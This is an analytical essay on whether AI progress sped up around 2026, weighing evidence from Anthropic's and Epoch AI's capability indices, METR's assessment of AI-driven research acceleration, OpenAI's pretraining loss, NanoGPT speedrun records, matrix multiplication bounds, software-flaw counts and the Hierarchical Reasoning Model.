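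The change took far longer to recognise than simulations had suggested. Ho and colleagues generated artificial scores in which the pace of progress doubled, and they reliably detected the change within two to three months. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted a single trend to the real data, which ran to November 2025, and noted only that the pace might already have changed. Epoch AI later dated the change to April 2024, nineteen months before the data ended. The simulations contained one clean break, and the researchers note that real accelerations may be more gradual. The real series also had a year-long lull before the change, a jump after it, and a changing set of benchmarks.

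## Claude Mythos Preview and the trend of 2026

On 7 April 2026, in the middle of the period covered by Epoch AI's straight line, the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was unusually good at hacking, and Anthropic did not release it to the general public. On the company's own capability index, it was about six months of progress ahead of a model only two months older. This was a single new observation for judging whether AI progress had changed pace.

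### One point on Anthropic's index

Anthropic adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index and added many internal benchmarks. Few of these overlap with Epoch AI's, so scores on the two scales are not directly comparable. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored about 153 on Anthropic's version, and Mythos Preview scored about 161. At the old pace of 15 to 16 points a year, that 8-point gain would take about six months.

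The system card, a document on capabilities and safety that Anthropic publishes with each model, gave the change in slope for two possible break dates.

| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

With the break at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only model after it, so the steeper line passes exactly through its score. The ratio of 4.28 therefore depends on one score and one gap between announcements. If Anthropic had announced the same score two months later, the ratio would have been about 2.1, by a rough calculation. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the new slope would continue. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but it kept the details secret.

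Nine days later Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which scored 1.0 point above the old trend line, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. This return toward the old line is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was a one-off, because the two models are not comparable. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times as large. A smaller model's score is little help in predicting how the next model the size of Mythos Preview will score.

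It is also unclear how surprising the 5.8-point gap was. Epoch AI's records scatter by about 3 points around its broken line, judging by the published fit. If Anthropic's index is equally noisy, Mythos Preview was a little under 2 standard deviations above expectation.

Outside estimates put the model near trend. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cites an estimate of about 161 on Epoch AI's scale and notes that it is probably slightly too high. Epoch AI's trend line from September, extended back to April, gives about 160. But the estimate of 161 was converted from Anthropic's own scores, so it was not an independent measurement. Anthropic's verdict differs from the outside one mainly because they use different baselines. Anthropic compared the model with its own earlier ones, while Epoch AI's line follows the best models of all developers, and Anthropic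 had been behind.

### Todd's four explanations

Todd, who writes about AI, offered four explanations that spring. The first combines a fluke with catching up, but the two lead to different forecasts, so the table separates them.

| Explanation | Reading | What later models should show |
|---|---|---|
| Fluke | Anomaly | The next model of the same size is back on the old line |
| Anthropic catching up with rivals | One-off breakthrough for Anthropic, nothing new for the field | Anthropic improves at the old pace from a higher level |
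| Unusually large training run | One-off breakthrough, or a temporary surge if a few more such runs follow | Gains slow once spending stops growing so fast |
| AI learning general agentic skills | Regime change on agentic tasks | Gains on long tasks stay fast or get faster |
| AI speeding up AI research | Regime change | Gains stay fast on many kinds of task |

Todd describes the large training run as bringing future capabilities into the present. If spending then returned to its earlier path, the next models would improve slowly until the old trend line caught up. On a chart of records, this would look just like the aftermath of a fluke, even though the capability was real.

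Todd thought the most likely explanations were a fluke, catching up or a large training run, but could not rule out the others. The objection to the research explanation was that the speed-up looked too small. Anthropic's staff had estimated in an informal poll that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Todd preferred an estimate of 1.6 times by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Because research also needs computing power, a 1.6-fold gain in labour would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

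### What became of Todd's indicators

Todd listed five things to watch over the next three months. One was METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, the task length at which a model should succeed four times out of five. Mythos Preview was expected to reach about 6 hours on this measure, and about 40 hours at 50% reliability. The longest task in the set would take a person 30 hours, and METR does not trust its measurements above 16 hours, so the tasks were too short to give a clear answer about this model. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities of public models had become harder to measure.

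Another indicator was whether the next one or two big releases would also be above trend. On Epoch AI's scale they were not, since the record stayed close to its straight-line trend through September. On Anthropic's scale, the fast pace continued.

Todd also wanted better estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers. The staff estimates kept rising, from a median of 2x in February to 4x for Mythos Preview and as much as 12x in October, but they still came from quick polls. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what the question had been and how long people had spent on it. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing. In July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa took a different approach, starting from Anthropic's report that contributors merged eight times as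 much code a day as before AI. He argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive, but others at METR disagreed.

The conversion from labour to progress matters as much as the polls. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats progress as the product of training compute and better algorithms, and assumes that labour and experiments matter equally for finding the algorithms. If s is the share of progress that used to come from algorithms and L is the gain in labour, this gives

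overall speed-up = (1 − s) + s · √L

| Gain in labour | Speed-up if s = 1/2 | Speed-up if s = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The top row reproduces Todd's estimate. Under this formula, AI would double the pace once it made researchers six to nine times as productive. Anthropic had estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed that spring, or about a 40-fold uplift. Even a perfect survey would not have settled the question, because people disagreed about the formula.

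The two remaining indicators were revenue and the price of computing power, and neither could distinguish between the readings, whichever way it moved. Todd noted that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. If two such companies start with equal revenue and keep growing at those rates, their combined revenue grows about 6.8-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, so total growth speeds up even though neither company's does. The rental price of AI chips had risen 30% in four months after years of falling, but a sudden fashion for coding tools could explain that just as well as a lasting change.

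### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Much better evidence became available in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team, equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff, studied Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October. It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

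METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is very close to the ratio of 1.86 that Anthropic had published in April for a break at Opus 4.5. The ratio of 4.28 for a break at Opus 4.6 is far outside the interval.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a ratio nearer 1.3 or 3. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) lists several reasons for this wide range. Different ways of analysing the index gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, the benchmarks may not reflect less well-defined work, and Anthropic may have tuned its models to the benchmarks.

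METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other factors had contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. That makes the large training run a less likely explanation for the whole year's acceleration, but it could still explain the jump at Mythos Preview.

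Outsiders cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The public case therefore consists of one index, built by Anthropic itself, and the judgment of people who saw more of the evidence.

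Another weakness of the index is that the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) read METR's findings differently in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong. In Epoch AI's public scores, the 2024 speed-up was mostly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models show no break until late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once, at different times. On this view, Anthropic's acceleration came from the reasoning breakthrough, a year late, and AI research assistants need not have caused it.

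This is a stronger form of Todd's catching-up explanation, in which Anthropic caught up in pace as well as level. It would be a regime change for the company but much less of one for the field. It fits the straight line in Epoch AI's records, but it does not explain why METR, having seen the redacted evidence, attributed most of the current pace to AI.

The jump and the new pace are also hard to separate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used an AI model to redraw METR's chart without Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models. The redrawn data fit a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old slope was fitted without a jump, so it counts part of the jump as faster growth. If dprkay is right, the pace to extrapolate is about 25 points a year rather than 29, but a few data points read off a published chart cannot settle this.

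### The spring caution in hindsight

Given what was known in April, Todd was right to say it was too early to tell. Even if the jump was real, the base rate from other technologies put the odds of a new pace at only about 1 to 5. The table extends Anthropic's index from its April value of 161 to early November, using each of the published slopes.

| Assumed pace | Points a year | Score in early November |
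|---|---|---|
| No change | 15.5 | 170 |
| Break at Opus 4.5 | 28.8 | 178 |
| Break at Opus 4.6 | 67.4 | 200 |

METR's later estimate of the pace implies a figure close to 178. A forecast that assumed no change would have been about 8 points too low, and one that used the steepest slope would have been about 22 points too high.

Todd's ranking of the explanations has held up less well. A fluke is now very unlikely, because the fast pace lasted for months after Mythos Preview. Todd reasonably doubted that AI assistance had produced the model itself, and Anthropic's interviews supported that doubt. But METR came to think that AI was the main reason the pace stayed high, which only later observations could have shown.

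Anthropic's own caution is harder to defend. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher than 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. With uncertainty this wide, 1.97 can't be distinguished from 2, but a strict cut-off let Anthropic reassure the public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

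### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A longer series that OpenAI published in November shows a much sharper bend. After pre-training, a model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the pieces that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) calls this log-perplexity and argues that developers should use it to compare models. A loss of 0.99 means the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to about 2.1 options.

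OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined lines to the losses and placed the break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 per year before the break and by 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

The new pace is about seven times the old one partly because the old pace was so low. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. That is a fall of 0.08 in roughly a year, so the new pace is about twice that of 2022 and 2023. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss then hardly changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4. The exception was the unusually large GPT-4.5 of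 early 2025, which scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did later. A single break cannot represent a fast period, a lull and another fast period.

Some of the lull may be a measurement artefact. After GPT-4, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures do not correct for this. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it could not produce the fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small.

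Loss also doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. So the 2024 speed-up hardly appears in the loss, and the 2026 break in the loss has not appeared in the capability scores. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation for the gap, that models differ in how well they use a long output. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may have supplied most of the gains at first, with pre-training taking over as those gains shrank. The capability trend could then stay straight even as the contribution from each source speeds up or slows down.

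In reply, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve, which has also fallen over time. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, values loss as a research tool, for instance to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but warns that a limit based on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

### A surge that has not ended

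In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) makes the most specific case for a temporary surge at OpenAI. The company had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model in spring 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its pre-training problems, it could use the accumulated ideas and spare computing power in a few quick steps. A backlog like this produces a steep fall that stops when the backlog is gone.

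The evidence for a lasting change at Anthropic comes mainly from its presumed cause. If AI assistance is responsible, the assistance will not disappear, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the year ahead. But in Cotra's analysis, the pace could still drop back, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and each further improvement then takes more work. Holding the pace at twice the old rate therefore requires AI to make researchers more productive every year. If AI's help stopped growing, progress would slow.

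Neither series can yet rule out a surge. The loss series may settle this sooner, since a backlog is finite. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. From 0.76, OpenAI would reach that range in about five months at the pace since February, or about three years at the earlier pace.

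## Records in NanoGPT training, matrix multiplication and software flaws

If AI is speeding up research in general, and not only inside one company, discoveries that anyone can count should be arriving faster. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR published *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, which plots every public series of discoveries they could find. They looked for changes of slope around January 2026, when they thought the effects of AI might become visible, and counted all discoveries, whether or not AI was credited. They drew what they call very loose conclusions that discoveries of software security flaws had risen sharply, results in mathematics had probably sped up, and records for faster algorithms had not.

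### Software flaws

The table gives the number of security flaws disclosed in four pieces or families of software. The fourth column scales the 2026 count up to a full year.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026, up to | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Flaws credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (file transfer) | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times | 18 |
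| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times | 26 |

At the 2025 rate, cURL would have had about four flaws by 24 June 2026. It had 36, which would almost never happen by chance. But cURL's yearly series has only one observation from 2026, which is not enough to distinguish a single bad year from a lasting change. The rise in four projects in the same year is better evidence, because a cause specific to cURL would not have raised Firefox's count.

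Counts of flaws need some care. Microsoft dates a flaw by when it publishes the fix, not when someone found it, so any break in its series comes late. Many of the newly found flaws are also minor. At cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. But the number of more serious flaws there also rose, from 2 in all of 2025 to 14 in less than half of 2026. The number of flaws that attackers use has grown much more slowly. The security firm VulnCheck, which METR cites, counted 10% more of them in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of known flaws grew by 45%. Attacks often come months after disclosure, so that gap may narrow.

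A temporary surge would look the same so far. A better search tool can quickly find many of the old flaws in old programs, after which the rate of discovery falls. Money may matter as much as the tools. The first explanation Cunningham and Rush suggest is that people are spending far more on looking for flaws, and Anthropic alone announced up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview for finding and fixing them. If the spending stops, the extra finds may stop too.

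### Mathematics and algorithms

The simplest measure of progress in mathematics is how fast people solve the problems on lists drawn up in advance. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100 open problems, and 13 of them were solved from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. In the first seven and a half months of 2026, mathematicians and AI models solved or partly solved three more. The old rate would have given about 1.2, and chance alone would produce three or more roughly one time in nine. Other lists are too short or have unreliable dates. For example, the website that tracks Paul Erdős's problems records when a problem's status changed on the site, which can be decades after someone solved it.

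METR collected seven series on algorithms and saw no clear change of slope in any. The cleanest series tracks the chess program Stockfish. A third party plays 20,000 games between each development version and the same frozen opponent, so the series can fall as well as rise, unlike a list of records. Stockfish has gained about 675 rating points since 2013, around 50 a year, with no sign of a faster pace. But some of the other series had little chance to show a change by August. For example, Gurobi, which makes commercial software for scheduling and similar problems, publishes one speed comparison a year and had not yet published one for 2026.

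Companies may also be finding faster algorithms without telling anyone, and discoveries that are hard to track tend to make a real acceleration look flat. Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, its AI system for improving code, had sped up a key operation in training its Gemini models by 23%, and OpenAI credited a model with raising the efficiency of its text generation by more than 15%. Outsiders don't know how many such gains go unannounced. Public announcements have the opposite bias because, as METR warned in July, people report AI's successes and rarely its failures. AI agents collected and analyzed all the data for the August note, and Cunningham and Rush audited the work but expect that mistakes remain.

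### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants start from the 124-million-parameter version of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 and always train on eight H100 chips until the loss on unseen web text falls to 3.28. In *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (April 2026), METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up.

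The gain since 2019 is much larger. Parker Whitfill estimates that training to GPT-2's level has become about 707 times faster on the same hardware, while Hans Gundlach estimates a 75-fold fall in cost. They agree that the amount of arithmetic required has fallen roughly 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, but Whitfill also counts gains from doing the arithmetic faster.

The speed-up was about 23-fold (707 / 31) over the five years before the contest and 31-fold in the contest's first 22 months. Most of what looks on a chart like a regime change in May 2024 was catching up, because the contest started from old code and contributors spent the first months adding techniques that leading developers already used. METR sorted every record by where its idea came from and found that only one of the first 20 had originated in the contest, compared with a third of those after January 2025. Over the whole period,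 imported ideas gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted ones 3.0-fold and invented ones 1.6-fold, which multiply to about the 31-fold total.

The one original idea among the first 20 records was Muon, the third record and METR's example of a breakthrough. Muon is an optimizer, the rule for adjusting a model's parameters after each batch of text. Developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it. Yet the ideas that METR rates as shallow or moderate account for about 21-fold of the 31-fold speed-up, leaving only about 1.5-fold for all the deep ideas and Muon together. Muon produced a large gain for a single record, but record 12 gained 30% with little insight, mostly by replacing hand-written code with the newly released FlexAttention library. The size of a record's gain is therefore a poor predictor of how much its idea will matter elsewhere.

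Progress was slow from January to August 2025. One commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* had assumed that the contest was saturated after a 15-fold gain in about eight months. Records then began to come regularly again. By the summer of 2026 there had been 82, for a total speed-up of 33-fold, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Two of the most active contributors, and an AI model that METR asked separately, estimated that each 1% speed-up took roughly 16 hours of human effort, most of it spent on ideas that failed.

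Four records had been credited to an AI system by March 2026, and five by August. METR rated none of the first four as deep. One of those four came from an AI agent that noticed the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, a bug that people had missed. METR notes that recent human records look much the same, so four cases cannot show that AI's ideas are shallower than people's.

The biggest gain came after both METR notes. In October, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the training time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by giving the model hints retrieved from short sequences of text. That was a bigger speed-up than all the improvements since the start of 2025 combined. The table compares it with the earlier periods, using times calculated from the published speed-ups where necessary.

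| Period | Time at start | Time at end | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 minutes | 3 minutes | 15-fold |
| January 2025 to March 2026 | 3 minutes | 86 seconds | 2.1-fold |
| March to summer 2026 | 86 seconds | 82 seconds | 1.05-fold |
| Summer to October 2026, before Brunborg | 82 seconds | 39.9 seconds | 2.1-fold |
| Brunborg's run | 39.9 seconds | 6.7 seconds | 6-fold |

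The pace had probably picked up before Brunborg's run, since the time halved in a few months. METR saw no acceleration in August because the halving had barely begun.

Brunborg lists 29 improvements that cut the time from 214 seconds to 132. The median one cut the time by 1.2% and the largest by 7.6%. Brunborg's run is roughly 100 sigma above an ordinary record, based on the scatter of those gains on a logarithmic scale. Any indicator search would keep an indicator for it, but because it is the newest observation, it could still be either a one-off breakthrough or the start of a faster pace. Better evidence would come from what other contributors achieve with retrieved hints, and from whether such hints help larger models at all.

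In the same list, the recorded time also rose without any change in the method. After record 21, someone timed the same code again under a new procedure and got 179.8 seconds instead of 176, and a software update raised that to 180.8. This 4.8-second increase is larger than most of the improvements that followed. An analyst who missed the re-timing would mistake the increase for a setback during the lull.

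No one seems to have published a proper break analysis of the series. According to a forum comment, an Andrews-type test placed the main break at record 12, with slower gains afterwards. That result comes from a summary written by Google's Gemini, so it needs checking. The test also measured gains per record, and the commenter notes that the records are spread very unevenly over time. If records come more often, progress per month can speed up even as gains per record shrink. Record 12 was also a large jump, which can lead such a test to show a change in trend where there is none.

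### The matrix multiplication exponent

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the school method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying this method repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks of a large matrix reduces the total to about n^2.807, where the exponent is the base-2 logarithm of 7. The matrix multiplication exponent is the lowest power that any method can approach, and each record in the series is a proof that it is no higher than some value.

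The table gives selected records. Those up to August 2026 come from a list in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026), except for one date, which is from METR. The last two come from *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026).

| Date | Exponent at most | Drop since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.8074 | 0.193 (from 3) |
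| 1979 | 2.7799 | 0.028 |
| 1981 | 2.522 | 0.258 |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 0.147 |
| 2010 | 2.3737 | 0.002 |
| 2024 | 2.371339 | 0.002 |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | 0.0002 |
| Late September 2026 | 2.258 | 0.113 |
| 2 October 2026 | 2.25 | 0.008 |

The computer scientist François Le Gall said in Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) that improvements since 1987 had been small and extremely hard to get. METR wrote in August that six improvements after 2010 had moved the record by only 0.0024. It added that every step was a human proof and that there was no sign of acceleration.

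This was a fair description, but weak evidence about the pace. Six records in fourteen years is one every two years and four months. At that pace, the probability of a new record in 2026 by mid-August was about 23%. If the pace had tripled in January, the probability would have been only about 55%. Seeing no record therefore favours the old pace over the tripled one by less than 2 to 1.

The first AI-assisted record came later that month. For forty years, every improvement had relied on the laser method, which ends in a large numerical optimisation. Any solution that meets the optimisation's constraints proves a bound. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual optimisation with one based on gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. This let them handle 7 million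 parameters instead of about 25,000 and lowered the bound by 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then refined the optimisation program, which brought the drop to 0.000162, less than half the average of the previous six, so the record does not stand out on the chart.

OpenAI's AI-generated proofs took a different route, through the multiplication of polynomials. OpenAI's argument shows that fast methods exist without constructing one. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, then built explicit methods, and Pass's formula shows how far the new idea goes. For each whole number c from 2 upwards, there are methods whose exponent comes as close as desired to

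(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

The construction packs c + 2 polynomial products into c multiplications but makes the polynomials slightly longer. At c = 10 the formula gives 2.367, below anything the laser method had achieved. At c = 100 it gives 2.261, and as c grows it approaches 9/4. These methods don't speed up real computers, because they are faster only for absurdly large matrices.

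On 6 October, four days after OpenAI released its 9/4 preprint, Zadeh published a new record for the older laser method, 2.37115924, an improvement of about 0.00002. Someone who followed only the laser method would have seen ordinary progress.

By AI Impacts' measure, the fall in the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent from 2.371177 to 2.25 equals about 720 years of progress at the 2010 to 2024 pace, but under four years at the 1978 to 1990 pace. The analyst has to decide which period counts as normal, because a jump looks much larger after a long period of slow progress. The jump was large on either count, and it was lasting because a proven bound remains true.

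The second gain, from 2.258 to 2.25, came within days and was about 20 times the average gain per record since 2010, but it did not begin a faster pace. Both bounds came from the same company and started from polynomial multiplication, so they were closer to one breakthrough in two parts. An analyst who set the first jump aside and judged the next gain on its own, usually a sensible procedure, would have wrongly concluded that the pace had increased.

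On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, though many researchers had expected 2. As Maier explains, the proof is by contradiction. If some method beat 9/4, one could use it to repeatedly compress a type of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network needed fewer resources than a separate theorem allows. OpenAI says it has also formalised this value in the proof assistant Lean for methods that only add, subtract and multiply. The paper's theorem also allows division, but Strassen showed in 1973 that division does not change the exponent for ordinary numbers.

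Under this proof the lower bound equals the upper bound, so no further record is possible. The growth series then has a gain of 0.113, another of 0.008, and zeros from then on. A step search run on it in 2030 would show progress stopping in October 2026, even if AI had by then made theoretical computer science ten times faster. In other series, more observations eventually separate a one-off breakthrough from a regime change. They cannot do so here, because the series would look the same whether 9/4 came from a single lucky idea or was the first of a thousand such results.

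### Reading many series together

Other series might show a change that the matrix multiplication exponent cannot. When researchers start making discoveries faster, the trend in each series need not change, since many series, such as one that tracks a single open problem, can jump only once. But more of them will jump in the same year.

Suppose a list has 100 open problems and researchers normally solve about 2% of them a year, roughly the rate on Green's list. They would then solve two a year on average, and six or more by chance less than 2% of the time. If the pace doubles, the yearly count has only about a one-in-five chance of reaching six. With 1,000 such problems, the expected number is 20 and the threshold is 29, which a doubled pace would reach about 97% of the time. Pooling the problems cuts the detection time from many years to one, although no single problem contains any information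 about pace.

Estimating a rate of breakthroughs requires a list of problems chosen before anyone knows which will be solved. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a catalogue of the mathematics that OpenAI released in October, lists the 9/4 bound as entry 107. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* covers results on sphere packing, error-correcting codes, groups and circuits, among others. This breadth suggests that matrix multiplication was not an isolated case. But both works list only successes, and nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many problems the models attempted and how many comparable results people would have found anyway.

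METR's seven algorithm series are a better sample, since Cunningham and Rush had chosen them before the autumn. Within eleven weeks of their note, two of the seven, the matrix multiplication exponent and the NanoGPT training time, had jumped far outside their recent range. Before 2026, a single new bound had lowered the exponent by more than 0.1 about once in 19 years. If large jumps were that rare in all seven series, two or more would fall in the same eleven weeks about once in 450 such periods. The calculation favors the idea of a faster pace, because nobody knows the true rate for the other series and the NanoGPT series is only two years old. It also doesn't show what caused the jumps, and only the matrix result is known to be AI's work.

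The calculation also assumes that the series are independent, which they are not if one company runs a new model on a hundred problems in the same month. A cluster of jumps might then reflect a temporary surge in spending, and the count would have to stay high for several years to rule that out. Similarly, dozens of problems solved with the same trick would be closer to one discovery than to dozens.

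A high yearly count of solved problems is harder to sustain as the list of open problems shrinks. If researchers solve 60 of 100 problems in one year, they cannot solve 60 the next, and the falling count will look like a slowdown. Dividing the number solved in a year by the number open at its start corrects for this. Even that rate will tend to fall, because the remaining problems are usually the hardest, unless someone keeps adding new ones of the same difficulty.

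## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a 27-million-parameter puzzle solver

Counting solved problems works when the list is long, but a surprising model is a single observation, and the next comparable one may be months away. Instead of waiting for one, researchers rebuilt the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), removed its parts one at a time and tested it on new puzzles, all within about two months of its release.

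### Two speeds and sixteen rounds

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, introduced a network with 27 million parameters that turns a puzzle grid into a finished grid. Most of the team works at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. The network contains two four-layer Transformers (the kind of neural network behind most language models), and each updates its own internal state:

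fast state = f(fast state, slow state, puzzle)

slow state = g(slow state, fast state)

The fast module runs twice while the slow state stays fixed, and then the slow module runs once. Two such cycles make a round. An output layer converts the slow state into an answer, and the next round starts from the final states of the previous one. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) calculates in *Less is More* that sixteen rounds amount to 384 layers of computation, although the network has eight layers.

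Wang and colleagues modelled the two speeds on the brain, where slower regions guide faster ones. During training, they compared the model's answer with the correct solution after every round and adjusted the parameters each time.

The model learned each kind of puzzle from about 1,000 examples, without first learning to predict text. The team made more Sudoku examples by swapping digits and rearranging rows and columns. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. HRM attempted 1,000 rotated, shifted or recoloured variants of each test grid, and the team submitted the two most common answers.

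The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, as reported by Wang and colleagues and Jolicoeur-Martineau.

| System | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 0 | 0 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | undisclosed | 0 | 0 | 34.5 | 3.0 |
| Transformer of HRM's size, one pass | 27 million | 0 | 0 | 21.0 | 0 |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |

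HRM beat a language model about 25,000 times its size on all four tests. Wang and colleagues called it a potential "transformative advancement toward universal computation", and the code received 10,000 stars on GitHub in two months. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid*, a paper on a later model of the same type, describes the result as a challenge to the belief that reasoning needs massive scale. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, thought the claims sounded false but probably weren't. If tiny networks could now reason, a group planning a year of work around a large model had good reason to worry.

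The summary of the HRM paper mentions 1,000 training samples and "nearly perfect" Sudoku in consecutive sentences, but the nearly perfect version had trained on 3.8 million puzzles. With 1,000, the model solved 55%. The comparison with language models was also partly lopsided, because HRM was trained on this kind of puzzle, while the language models had no special training on it and answered through their ordinary interfaces. An ordinary Sudoku program also solves these puzzles, after about 22 guesses on average.

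### Hidden puzzles and missing parts

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark and keeps a set of puzzles off the internet to check claims like HRM's, published *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* in August 2025. HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, against about 41% on the 400 public ones. Sampling error alone gives that gap a standard error of about 5 points, and the two sets differ somewhat in difficulty. ARC Prize considered the drop on the high side of normal and noted that a model overfitted to the public puzzles might have fallen to 10% or less. On ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress.

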